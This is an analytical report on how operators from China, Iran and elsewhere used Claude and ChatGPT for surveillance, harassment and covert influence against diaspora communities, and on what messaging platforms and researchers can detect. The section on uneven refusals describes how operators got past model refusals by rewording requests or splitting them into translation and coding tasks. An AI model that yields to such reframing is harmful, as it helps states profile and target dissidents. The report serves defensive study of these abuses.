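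A third set of accounts worked on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic links one account to a city's cyber police, one to a police academy student and one to a local state security bureau. The bureau produced daily briefings on overseas dissidents and wrote a manual on its method for colleagues, including a prompt telling Claude to act as an analyst for the Chinese state. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious in the case because they resemble scouting before an operation.

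Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen note in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026) that Anthropic's report does not show that such reconnaissance led to physical attacks. The anoni.net community summarises their argument in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026).

Other operators built systems to sort large numbers of people or posts. A Chinese contractor processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials, scored them for political sensitivity and catalogued dissidents and diaspora groups as threats to stability. In Iran, one security unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A related unit made a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected users' identities from social networks. Both units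 fed data into a case-management system called Arman, where each person's file had a tab labelled "action" and fields for beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. His point about targets is probably right for communities, since nearly all the groups in these cases had been targets for years, but it may be less true of individuals. The religious dossiers covered private citizens as well as cardinals, and an office that can complete thousands of files a month can open one on someone who would not have justified a week of an analyst's time.

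### Harassment of named critics

The user whose account OpenAI described in February called the work "cyber special operations". The user's status reports, which ChatGPT edited, described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. The user mentioned over 100 tactics, including flooding conversations with irrelevant posts, hacking livestreams, attacking dissidents' mental health and targeting their families. The user also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the case revealed a lot about China's strategy for influence operations and transnational repression, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried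 using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

Most of the evidence about scale comes from these status reports, and people who write progress reports for their superiors have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore searched for public traces of what the user described.

The user claimed that operators had spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. The Chinese service of Voice of America, the US state-funded broadcaster, reported in October 2023 that such material had spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary on 24 August 2023.

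The user said operators turned X's own rules against Hui Bo, another critic on the platform, by insulting him until he answered in kind and then reporting his replies thousands of times. They also created dozens of accounts that copied his, so that a search for him would turn up the fakes. On 29 November 2025, OpenAI saw that X had restricted Hui's account and that the search results were full of imitations. It also found five imitations on Bluesky, all created on 5 December 2024, which fitted the user's claim that operators had taken dissidents' names there before the dissidents could use them.

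The best-known target was Li Ying, who runs the X account "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher" and publishes protest footage and censored news from China. The user described attacks on Li and on Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group. OpenAI found an X account that had posted nine replies to one of Li's tweets in January 2025, some of them insulting Li and the group or accusing them of spying. The account did not post again until November, when it posted the hashtag from the campaign against Japan's prime minister.

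That last match is the strongest because the hashtag was rare, the user had named it in a status report, and the account that posted it had already harassed Li. The other matches show that somebody did roughly what the user described, but not who. X might have restricted Hui's account for unrelated reasons, and a boastful official could have falsely claimed credit for a fake obituary that the press had already covered. OpenAI says it cannot attribute the funeral account to any specific operation.

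Some of the actions the user claimed would have left no public trace. The user said that operators had sent terrorist images to a pro-Taiwan X user by direct message, which only the platform and the two people in the conversation can see. The user also said that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements broke the law. OpenAI said that it could not prove or disprove every claim, because some could be checked only with evidence held by the platforms and others concerned events offline.

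The user also reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments. That is under 0.3 per cent, a failure by the usual measures of reach. But a harassing post can harm its target even if no one else reads it. The user claimed that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up. The accounts of Li, Hui and the pro-Taiwan user were still active at the end of November 2025, but OpenAI does not say whether they had lost followers or posted less. When Pundyk and colleagues earlier interviewed people who had received digital threats from abroad, they found fear, isolation, self-censorship and withdrawal from advocacy.

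Surveillance had supplied some of the material for this harassment. According to the user, operators set up a website called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. In 2024, OpenAI had found a site with those words as its logo and linked it to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence network.

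Li became a target again, this time of the network that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 for its posts about American data centres. The operators asked ChatGPT for public information about him and then for short insults to post at his team's account, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. They also tried to harass the commentators Lu Yiheng and Xu Chi and an X account called @SydneyDaddy1. OpenAI believes that the operators worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, which would mean that a provincial government can now pay a contractor to harass critics overseas.

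### Persuasion from inside the community

The same June network also used a subtler tactic on overseas Chinese. Its operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT to write messages from these personas to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, encouraging him to talk about the failures of American policy. They wanted him to expose the country's "dark side". OpenAI thought the tactic was new.

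If the fake fans' messages influenced the YouTuber, it would be very hard to detect, because outsiders could not tell a video the messages had prompted from one he would have made anyway. He is a real person who would believe he was responding to his audience, and his videos would contain nothing written by an AI. His viewers would probably trust him more than a new account or a state broadcaster. OpenAI does not say whether he received the messages or acted on them.

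In the operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), the operator was an exile group and many of its targets lived in Iran. The MEK opposes the Iranian government. Many of its members live in Albania, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, is based in Paris, according to EUAA's *Treatment of Individuals Affiliated with MEK by Government* (2026). The MEK is not a state, so the operation falls outside the definition of transnational repression, though it used much the same methods.

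The operators scraped over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They then had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people. They also used the impersonation accounts to send an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

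Here the persuasion was also surveillance, because people told a trusted activist what they thought and their answers went into files. Those files endanger the people in them even if the MEK means them no harm, because anyone who stole a copy would have a list of Iranian dissidents with their locations and arrest records.

The rest of the campaign was ordinary covert publicity for the MEK. Operators ran coordinated Instagram accounts whose early posts avoided naming the group. They made AI-generated presenters who looked like average Iranians and spoke Persian. They replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A Persian speaker who had followed those protests might notice the changed word at once, but a translation tool would translate both slogans correctly without flagging the change.

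### Who can get into a private group

The operators in these cases could read conversations that researchers, journalists and regulators cannot. Anthropic doesn't explain how the operator in the Uyghur case extracted messages from its 100 WhatsApp groups, but other cases suggest several ways in:

- **Fake members.** S2T, a commercial intelligence vendor that appears to be Israeli and Singaporean, advertised fake accounts that could infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and harvest their member lists. The offer appeared in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories wrote about in 2023.
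- **Impersonated members.** The MEK operation used the identity of an activist whose contacts already trusted him.
- **Extra devices.** A group that Anthropic ties to Russian espionage linked itself to victims' WhatsApp accounts as an additional device. It hid read receipts so that the victims would not notice, and exported Russian and Ukrainian conversations in bulk. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.

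These methods work without breaking end-to-end encryption, because the intruder becomes one of the people or devices entitled to read the messages. Larger groups are therefore much easier to enter. Suppose each member independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an informant, a fake or the owner of a compromised phone. A family group of 20 would then have about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a WhatsApp group with the maximum of 1,024 members would have about a 64 per cent chance.

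Monitors have the same technical options as influence operators but cannot ethically use most of them. A researcher who joined a Uyghur group under a false name would be doing what the state's agents do, and would give members another reason to distrust newcomers. Monitors also need many groups to agree before they can see what is happening across a community, while an operator needs only one way in.

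AI helps influence operators work in languages they don't speak, but it doesn't give monitors access to private messages. Using Claude, somebody with no Arabic kept up a conversation in Syrian dialect for days. The same model could help a fact-checker in Sydney or Toronto read Uyghur or Persian messages, but only if somebody supplied them.

Anthropic learned what was in the WhatsApp groups because the operator fed the messages to Claude, and the members probably don't know that anyone took them. Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to warn affected communities in languages and formats they can understand. Google and Apple already notify their own users of state-backed attacks, but most people whom an operator profiles with Claude are not Claude users, so Anthropic may have no way to contact them individually. As of 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI,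 DeepMind or xAI to the proposal. A community-wide warning would also carry risks, because the operator could read it, and members might start suspecting one another without reason if the attribution were wrong.

These cases are good evidence that operators value private groups, mainly as places to collect information and find people to approach. They don't show how often anyone uses AI to spread political messages inside diaspora groups. The Uyghur operator took messages from WhatsApp, but Anthropic's account doesn't show it posting propaganda there.

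### Uneven refusals

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the stability-maintenance cases. In one, Claude refused to produce a weekly report. After the user rephrased the request, Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", in categories that included intercepting people on their way to file official complaints, summoning them for coercive talks and monitoring their movements. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

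In other cases, models also refused some requests but helped with related work. In the Uyghur case, Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but it wrote and quality-checked the recruitment messages. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but did much of their programming, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance tools. OpenAI's models refused to plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister but edited a report on its progress.

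Judging by these cases, the models often refused when a request named the harm, and often helped when the same project was presented as translation, formatting or code. Each of those tasks is harmless in most conversations. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend that companies look for workflows that combine social media monitoring, geolocation, inferences about people's politics and profiles of their vulnerabilities. This should work better than a list of forbidden words, since an operator who avoids the word "control" still has to locate people. It would also flag some legitimate work, such as that of a human rights investigator who monitors accounts, geolocates videos and infers which militia a man supports. There are fewer innocent reasons to profile ordinary people's weaknesses, so that element should probably count for most.

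Refusing a request is more useful than banning the account afterward. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to the two Iranian units, but one unit had already put its Firefox extension into use.

### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Some of the behaviour in these cases also appears in older allegations, which prosecutors made without ChatGPT prompts or other evidence from AI companies. In 2023 the US Department of Justice charged 34 officers of China's national police over a campaign against dissidents living in the United States and other countries. It alleged that the campaign included harassment through fake social media accounts, hacking into livestreams and attempts to recruit sympathetic influencers. The ChatGPT user in OpenAI's case later described very similar tactics.

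In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes S2T or somebody acting for it was using. The account's user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Diaspora was one of six population groups in the scheme. The user also had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics, and had prepared more than 255 synthetic accounts. This work closely resembled the brochure that Forbidden Stories had found among leaked files from the Colombian military, in which fake accounts were a step towards phishing and taking over people's devices. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used phishing or device takeover against real targets.

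The MEK case has a precedent in Heshmat Alavi, a supposed Iranian activist whose articles appeared in the press. The Intercept (2020) reported that a team of MEK members in Albania ran the persona. One of its sources, the defector Hassan Heyrani, said he had helped manage it. Whoever ran the Alavi account then admitted that the name was a pseudonym but refused to reveal who was behind it, arguing that no sane activist would do so and that it would endanger relatives. Defectors may have grudges, and the safety argument is reasonable for an Iranian dissident, but it doesn't answer the claim that Alavi was several people.

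This outside evidence makes the companies' accounts of who is targeted and how more credible, but it reveals little about AI. The American charges, the S2T brochure and the Alavi persona show that operators used fake identities and coordinated harassment before they could use chatbots to write for them. The evidence for what AI adds, such as fluent Syrian dialect or thousands of investigations a month from one office, still comes almost entirely from the companies that sell the models.

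### Denials and the limits of attribution

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations* reports that the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about OpenAI's February report, said she was not familiar with it and did "not see any basis for this accusation". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says* reports that China's embassy in Washington responded to the June report by opposing "groundless attacks or smears against China". Neither response addressed the hashtag, the accounts or the police unit. Anthropic's accounts of the S2T and MEK cases include no response from either organisation.

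*Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the dissidents' view, treated the February findings as confirmation of what Li and others had experienced for years. It took the figure of 300 operators in one province as documented fact, while OpenAI had reported it only as the user's claim.

The companies vary in how precisely and how confidently they identify operators. OpenAI investigated the cyber special operations and the data-centre network, and Anthropic investigated the other cases in the table.

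| Case | Operator, according to the company | Stated confidence | Outside evidence cited for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber special operations | Individual linked to Chinese law enforcement | None given | Matching public posts; US charges over similar tactics |
| Data-centre network | Chinese technology company with provincial government clients | "Likely" | None specific to the company |
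| Uyghurs in Syria | Contractor for Chinese state security | Low | None |
| Religious dossiers | Operation aligned with the Chinese government | None given | None |
| Stability maintenance | City-level police and state security bodies | None given | None |
| Chinese news briefings | Contractor with government clients | Medium | None |
| Iranian surveillance units | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies | High | None |
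| S2T | S2T or somebody acting for it | None given | Forbidden Stories investigation |
| MEK | People linked to the MEK, at least four of them working for NCRI media | Central direction likely but unverified | None |

An AI company is well placed to see what an operator wants, because prompts can contain internal templates, official jargon and occasionally a user's job title. One of the users behind the religious dossiers disclosed being an information security officer for the Chinese state. Prompts are much weaker evidence of who gave the orders. A contractor bidding for police work would use the police's vocabulary and forms, and might build a sample dossier before it had a client. In the Uyghur case, Anthropic could judge with only low confidence whether it was watching a contractor or the security service itself.

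Another reason for doubt is that each company sees only its own users. Pundyk and colleagues note that Anthropic's findings reflect what one company could detect over a short period, but they value the operational detail, which earlier warnings about AI and repression mostly lacked. They suspect that OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI encounter similar operations, and they want standardised reporting so that outsiders can compare the companies' findings. AI may also make it easier for governments to deny responsibility. Tech Policy Press warns that a government could blame an AI agent, claiming that it acted on its own or that someone else manipulated it.

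The cases mostly concern Chinese, Uyghur, Tibetan and Iranian targets, along with hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora whom an Iranian operator profiled with Claude. None of the 16 published influence cases is about Vietnamese, Latino or South Asian communities abroad. As with smaller languages, this may be because operators don't target these communities or because the companies don't detect it when they do.

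## What messaging companies can detect without reading messages

WhatsApp knows who wrote to whom and when, the phone number behind each account, when that number registered, some details of the device, and how many people belong to each group. End-to-end encryption hides none of this from the company, and its anti-spam systems depend on this information.

### How bulk accounts stand out

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes banning accounts at three stages: at registration, during messaging, and after user reports. The company checks registration data and how fast an account sends messages, according to The Next Web (2019). In a WhatsApp example repeated by Gadgets 360 (2019), an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, almost certainly belongs to an abuser. No one can type that fast. The test doesn't require translation, so it should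 work as well in Telugu as in English.

Registration data can also expose accounts that have hardly been used. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts, created in Pakistan and probably stockpiled for scammers. They had posted so little that Meta had almost no behaviour to analyse, but their registrations differed from those of ordinary users. A script had also given them Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would choose, one roughly equivalent to "SSSSS KKKKK". A language model could produce convincing Hindi names for almost nothing, so names will probably stop being a useful clue before registration data does.

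Companies can also look for signs of abuse in the devices that accounts use. In a gift-card fraud on Facebook, Meta found that a small number of devices were connected to a disproportionately large share of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages. WhatsApp also monitors requests to link a new device to an existing account, the method that the Russian-linked spies in Anthropic's report used to read their victims' chats. When a request looks suspicious, WhatsApp now warns the user and shows where it came from.

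Forwarding counters slow the spread of messages without revealing much to the company. Each forwarded message carries a count of how many times people have passed it on. Once the count reaches five, WhatsApp labels the message "forwarded many times" and lets a user send it to only one chat at a time. The count is encrypted along with the message, so the phone enforces the limit and WhatsApp does not learn which rumour is spreading. Copying the text into a new message restarts the count from zero.

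WhatsApp sees the text of a private message only if somebody chooses to share it. When a user reports a person or group, the app sends the company up to the last five messages that the user received from them.

### A campaign through trusted members

The invented Telugu campaign used 60 phone numbers to post 300 messages, or five per number. Spread over a month, that is one message per number every six days, which no limit on sending rates would catch. Each post in a full group would still reach more than a thousand people.

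Sixty new numbers joining many large groups might still stand out in India. Firstpost's *WhatsApp bans over 2 million accounts every month*, drawing on the 2019 white paper, reported that about 90 per cent of messages there went from one person to another and that most groups had fewer than ten members. But if the consultancy instead paid 60 people who already belonged to the groups, such as shopkeepers and party volunteers, to post from their own phones, their numbers would be years old, their contacts would be real and they would post about as often as before. The only signs of a change would be the payments and the text of the messages, and WhatsApp would have access to neither.

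Some protections favour an operator who recruits insiders. WhatsApp shows a safety notice when someone outside a user's contacts adds them to an unfamiliar group, and it silences the group until the user decides to stay. An operator can avoid this notice by recruiting a neighbour who is already in the group.

That leaves user reports, which can expose a small campaign if its targets become suspicious. In August 2024 Meta announced that WhatsApp had blocked a small cluster of accounts that Iranian hackers used to pose as technical support for companies such as Google and Microsoft, after some of the targets reported them. But people who believe a message have no reason to report it. Meta found that donors to fake charities often never learn that anyone cheated them, and the same is probably true of a voter who hears a false rumour from a friend.

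Meta maintains that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI. Every influence network in its August report used generative AI in some form, and Meta identified them all through behaviour, technical indicators and analysis of their connections. This is good evidence that AI does not hide a network of fake accounts, but it is of little use for judging campaigns without fake accounts, which these methods would be unlikely to find even if the campaigns did not use AI.

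### How many accounts WhatsApp bans

The most regular figures come from India, whose 2021 IT rules require monthly reports. WhatsApp's reports give separate counts for users' grievances and for its own prevention and detection. WhatsApp banned 5,470,958 accounts with Indian numbers in April 2026, according to Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies* (2026). It banned more than 9.8 million in June 2025, according to Greater Kashmir's *WhatsApp bans over 98 lakh accounts in India in June*. The drop could mean that there were fewer spammers, that spammers had become better at avoiding detection, or that WhatsApp had changed its rules.

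WhatsApp banned about 1.98 million of the June accounts, or 20 per cent, before any user complained. In 2019 it was banning over two million accounts a month worldwide, more than 75 per cent of them without a recent user report. The two percentages may not be comparable, because an account with only an old complaint would be left out of the first but included in the second, so they don't prove that automatic detection has got worse.

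Worldwide, WhatsApp banned over 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025). Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) gives a figure of 10.9 million for the whole year, but that figure covers Facebook and Instagram, so it does not update the WhatsApp total. Neither total shows how many accounts, if any, WhatsApp banned for political influence, or what languages their owners used.

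Stricter rules would catch more operators but also lock out more innocent people. On 3 August 2026, WhatsApp put some accounts under review for up to 24 hours. It told users it was checking "account activity and device info", according to IANS's *WhatsApp users report accounts under review, access disrupted* (2026). One user complained that her work depended on the app. The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026) quoted a WhatsApp spokesperson as saying of the company's bans that "sometimes we get this wrong".

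### Frauds that crossed several services

In 2025 WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI acted together against a scam centre in Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat, then moved people who answered to Telegram. There they told them to like TikTok videos, showed them their supposed earnings and asked them to deposit cryptocurrency. Meta said that scammers switch services so that each company sees only part of the fraud. In the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* (2025), the British consumer group Which? welcomed the announcement but said that Meta "must do much more".

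Meta's account closely matches a case that OpenAI had published in June 2025 as Wrong Number, after the scammers happened to text one of its investigators. Both involved paid likes and a scooter-rental scheme. The evidence was spread across several companies:

| Step | Did OpenAI have the text? | Who else could have evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer by SMS | Yes, ChatGPT wrote it | Phone networks |
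| First messages on WhatsApp | Apparently not, they were routine | WhatsApp, from accounts and sending patterns |
| "Mentor" on Telegram | In part, through translation | Telegram |
| Likes on TikTok | No text needed | TikTok |
| Cryptocurrency deposit | In part, through messages demanding money | Payment services |

WhatsApp could have seen an account contacting strangers but not what it told them. OpenAI could read many of the later conversations because the scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and their targets' languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. OpenAI's investigators also used AI translation to follow the conversations. An operator who needs AI translation may therefore expose a private conversation to an AI company even when the app encrypts it, while one who speaks the target's language would not.

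In the Date Bait case, which OpenAI described in February 2026, scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. There, human workers and automated messages pressed them for increasingly large payments. OpenAI saw the scammers' status reports, which implied hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but could not verify them. The company that sold the advertisements could have identified who paid for them, and Telegram could have seen which accounts received the men. A shared tracking link or code would let the companies match their records without exchanging every conversation.

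Platforms and AI companies can give each other leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In a political case, Meta removed 24 Facebook and Instagram assets of the Burke Institute after OpenAI shared what it knew.

Wrong Number, Date Bait and the 2026 Cambodian case were frauds, not political influence operations. Influence operators also move people from public services into private chats, and companies can pool evidence about them in the same way, but influence operations are probably harder to detect. A fraudster has to ask for money, which leaves payment records and angry victims (some of Wrong Number's targets demanded refunds), while an influence operator can succeed without asking for anything. A scam centre also needs a constant supply of strangers, so it sends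 the kind of bulk messages that WhatsApp is good at catching.

### Proposals for seeing more

The least intrusive proposal is to make reporting easier. When a Messenger chat with a new contact resembles a scam, the app can ask the user to share recent messages for AI review, according to ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026). Meta has also supported Sago, a chatbot run by Mythos Labs. People in Southeast Asia forward suspicious messages to it through WhatsApp or Messenger, and it works in more than 40 languages, including Javanese and Burmese. Mythos Labs gives authorities and civil society groups summaries that don't identify users, and shares no user data with Meta. A similar service for political messages would resemble the tiplines that fact-checkers already run.

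Critics of reporting point out that it hands over other people's words without their consent, and defenders reply that the recipient of a letter could always show it to someone else. Abuse of the reporting system is a more serious problem. The Chinese operators who reported the dissident Hui Bo thousands of times could do the same to a WhatsApp account, so the company has to judge the content of the reported messages and not just count complaints.

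A second proposal is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it, by comparing it with a list of known material or running a classifier. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos for known child abuse images as users uploaded them to its cloud service. Within weeks, researchers had produced harmless images that Apple's matching software confused with others. Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that such systems create a way into everyone's phone, which governments could extend to other content and attackers could exploit. Apple had responded to the concern about governments by promising to use only images listed by child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions, and to act only after many matches. It dropped the plan in 2022. The European Commission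 proposed compulsory detection of child abuse material that year, but in November 2025 the EU's governments agreed on a version without that requirement.

Apple's safeguards would not transfer well to influence operations. Child abuse images are illegal everywhere, whereas a claim that officials will rig an election may be a lie, a mistake or a legitimate warning. A new rumour would not be on any list. A classifier could look for new rumours, but if it wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent messages in every billion. A checker that warned only the user would be far less dangerous, but it would give monitors no information.

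India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to be able to trace a message to its first sender in India when a court or an authorised official orders it. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court that year, arguing that it would have to keep a fingerprint of every message because it could not know which one an official would ask about. The government replied that the orders were only for serious offences, that officials had to try less intrusive methods first and that services need not reveal any content. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) proposed a technical compromise in which the service could reconstruct a message's path only after a recipient reported it.

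Tracing messages only when someone reports them addresses much of the objection to mass record-keeping, but a malicious report could still expose a whistleblower. Tracing would also identify only a phone number. In the invented campaign, that number might belong to a paid volunteer, and someone would then have to trace the money to the consultancy.

### What European law opens to researchers

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, researchers can ask very large platforms for data that is already public on the service, and academics vetted by a national regulator can ask for non-public data. Detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. Both kinds of request must be for research on risks to the EU, such as election manipulation.

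On WhatsApp, these rights apply to Channels, which had an average of 51.7 million monthly EU users in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters' *EU to make WhatsApp more responsible for tackling harmful content* (2026). The European Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026, and Meta had until mid-May to comply with the extra duties, which include reporting on moderation staff by EU language. The Commission and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervise compliance. Researchers cannot use the Act to read private messages or groups. It is less clear whether they could obtain a count of how often users forward a channel's posts into private chats.

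Timing may limit even researchers' access to Channels, because vetting can take months and WhatsApp said it would keep posts for only 30 days. Researchers have also complained about Meta's procedures on its other platforms. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data, which Meta disputed.

Telegram's public channels and groups also count as a platform, but the stronger duties depend on size. Telegram reported an EU audience of 41 million in February 2024, below the 45 million threshold. Researchers have no right under these provisions to data from a service that has not been designated.

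### What Meta and Telegram disclose

Meta discloses far more about influence operations than Telegram does, although Meta cannot read WhatsApp's private chats and Telegram can read most of its own. Meta used to publish threat reports roughly every quarter and now does so twice a year. For each network, it typically gives the number of accounts, Pages and followers, the country of origin and any advertising spending. It also shares technical indicators for other investigators to use.

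Some of these cases involve diasporas and minorities that rarely appear in the AI companies' reports. The August report includes a Russian campaign aimed partly at Armenians in Germany, France and the United States. It used an invented 25-year-old called Ani, who supposedly split her time between Berlin and Yerevan. In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) summarised an Iranian operation that targeted Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany.

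But the influence cases in the August report count only assets on Facebook and Instagram. WhatsApp appears elsewhere in the report, in connection with spyware and account security. Meta's report under the EU's disinformation code for the second half of 2025 also formally covers WhatsApp, but the fake-account totals it highlights, 692 million in one quarter and 1.1 billion in the next, are for Facebook (Meta, 2026). Readers cannot tell whether WhatsApp found no influence operations, looked for none or chose not to publish them.

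Telegram publishes running totals of the groups and channels it blocks, with separate counts for terrorist content and child abuse. It has no equivalent of Meta's case reports, so what the public knows about influence operations on Telegram comes mainly from other companies, governments and researchers. Four of the nine networks in the main case study list of Meta's August report also used Telegram, including one that impersonated Ukrainian politicians in its channels. Only Telegram could close those channels, though Meta could remove the networks' Facebook and Instagram accounts.

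## What researchers have measured on WhatsApp and Telegram

Researchers outside the companies can get WhatsApp messages by running a tipline, by joining groups whose invitation links are public, or by asking users to donate messages from groups they belong to. Each method gives them a different set of messages, so their percentages may be far from the true figures for WhatsApp as a whole. Much of this work comes from India, and Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University has worked on studies using all three methods.

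### Tips from the 2019 Indian election

A tipline receives only the messages people choose to forward. In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) tested how closely those messages resembled what was circulating on WhatsApp. They used the tipline of Checkpoint, a project led by the Indian organisation PROTO, which advertised a WhatsApp number and asked people to send it doubtful messages about the Indian election. The tipline received 157,995 messages from March to June 2019. The researchers compared these with about 669,000 texts and 1.3 million images that Garimella and Eckles (2020) had collected over the same months from more than 5,000 public groups discussing Indian politics.

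To match images, a program reduced each one to a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone saves the picture in another format. Two images with nearly the same fingerprint counted as the same image. For texts, a language model turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and two messages matched if their lists had a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 is identical. An earlier test of this rule gave an F1 score of 0.73 (F1 accounts for both missed and false matches, and 1 is perfect). The average for English and Hindi was 0.85, so the model must have done worse in some of the other five languages, which included Telugu.

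The tipline had received 67 per cent of the images that people shared more than 100 times in the public groups, but only 23 per cent of the equally popular texts. Part of that gap may come from the matching, since people can alter texts more easily than pictures. Published fact-checks covered an even smaller share. When Kazemi and colleagues compared 119 popular texts with claims that Indian fact-checkers had published, they found matches for only 12, or about 10 per cent. They suspect that fact-checkers were mostly following Facebook and Twitter.

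Tips also came early for the most popular images. About 80 per cent of the most-shared tenth reached the tipline before they appeared in any monitored group, presumably because they were already circulating in private chats. About half of all matched images did so. But most sharing happened before a fact-checker could have acted on a tip. Among items that appeared in both the tipline and the groups, only 39 per cent of image shares and 32 per cent of text shares came after the first tip. The two findings are consistent if the most popular tenth of images accounted for less than about half of all shares.

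An Indian journalist read the 559 clusters of similar texts that had at least five different messages, and judged that 257 contained a checkable claim. The largest cluster about the election told voters what to do if their names were missing from the roll or if someone had already voted in their place. It said they should demand a "challenge vote" or a "tender vote", and that enough tender votes would force a new poll. The tipline received this false advice 2,121 times, in 213 versions and five languages. The advice closely resembles the invented Telugu rumour about rigging, and the tipline caught it easily. But the researchers had only anonymous codes for the people who sent tips and no record of who had sent those people the message, so they could not have distinguished an organised campaign from a rumour passed on by worried people.

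Hindi made up 47 per cent of the messages in the 257 clusters and English 35 per cent. Telugu made up roughly 2 per cent, or about 50 messages in four months. PROTO had advertised the tipline mostly in Hindi and English.

### Tips in English, Hindi and Telugu

By 2021 six Indian fact-checking organisations, working together as the Ekta consortium, were running their own tiplines. Shahi and Hale studied the text tips these organisations had answered from March to May of that year, when four states and one territory held elections. After cleaning the data, they had 580 claims from 451 users. They left out images, audio and video, although only about 38 per cent of tips were text.

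| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 271 | 199 | 110 |
| Users | 237 | 173 | 61 |
| Share about elections | 13% | 34% | 37% |
| Share rated true | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Share without a true or false rating | 64% | 74% | 57% |
| Average days until a published check | 2.15 | 2.98 | 3.2 |

Telugu speakers waited about a day, or 50 per cent, longer than English speakers for an answer. The study does not show why. The organisations may have had fewer Telugu staff, or English answers may have come faster because 44 per cent of the English claims were about COVID-19, which many people were already checking. The Telugu sample is also small, with 110 claims from 61 people, so a few individuals could shape it.

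In every language, fact-checkers gave no verdict on the accuracy of most tips. Some tips were too vague to check, like a message in Hindi written in Latin letters that said only "about hospital's negligence". Others were not claims (one user asked for the capital of India).

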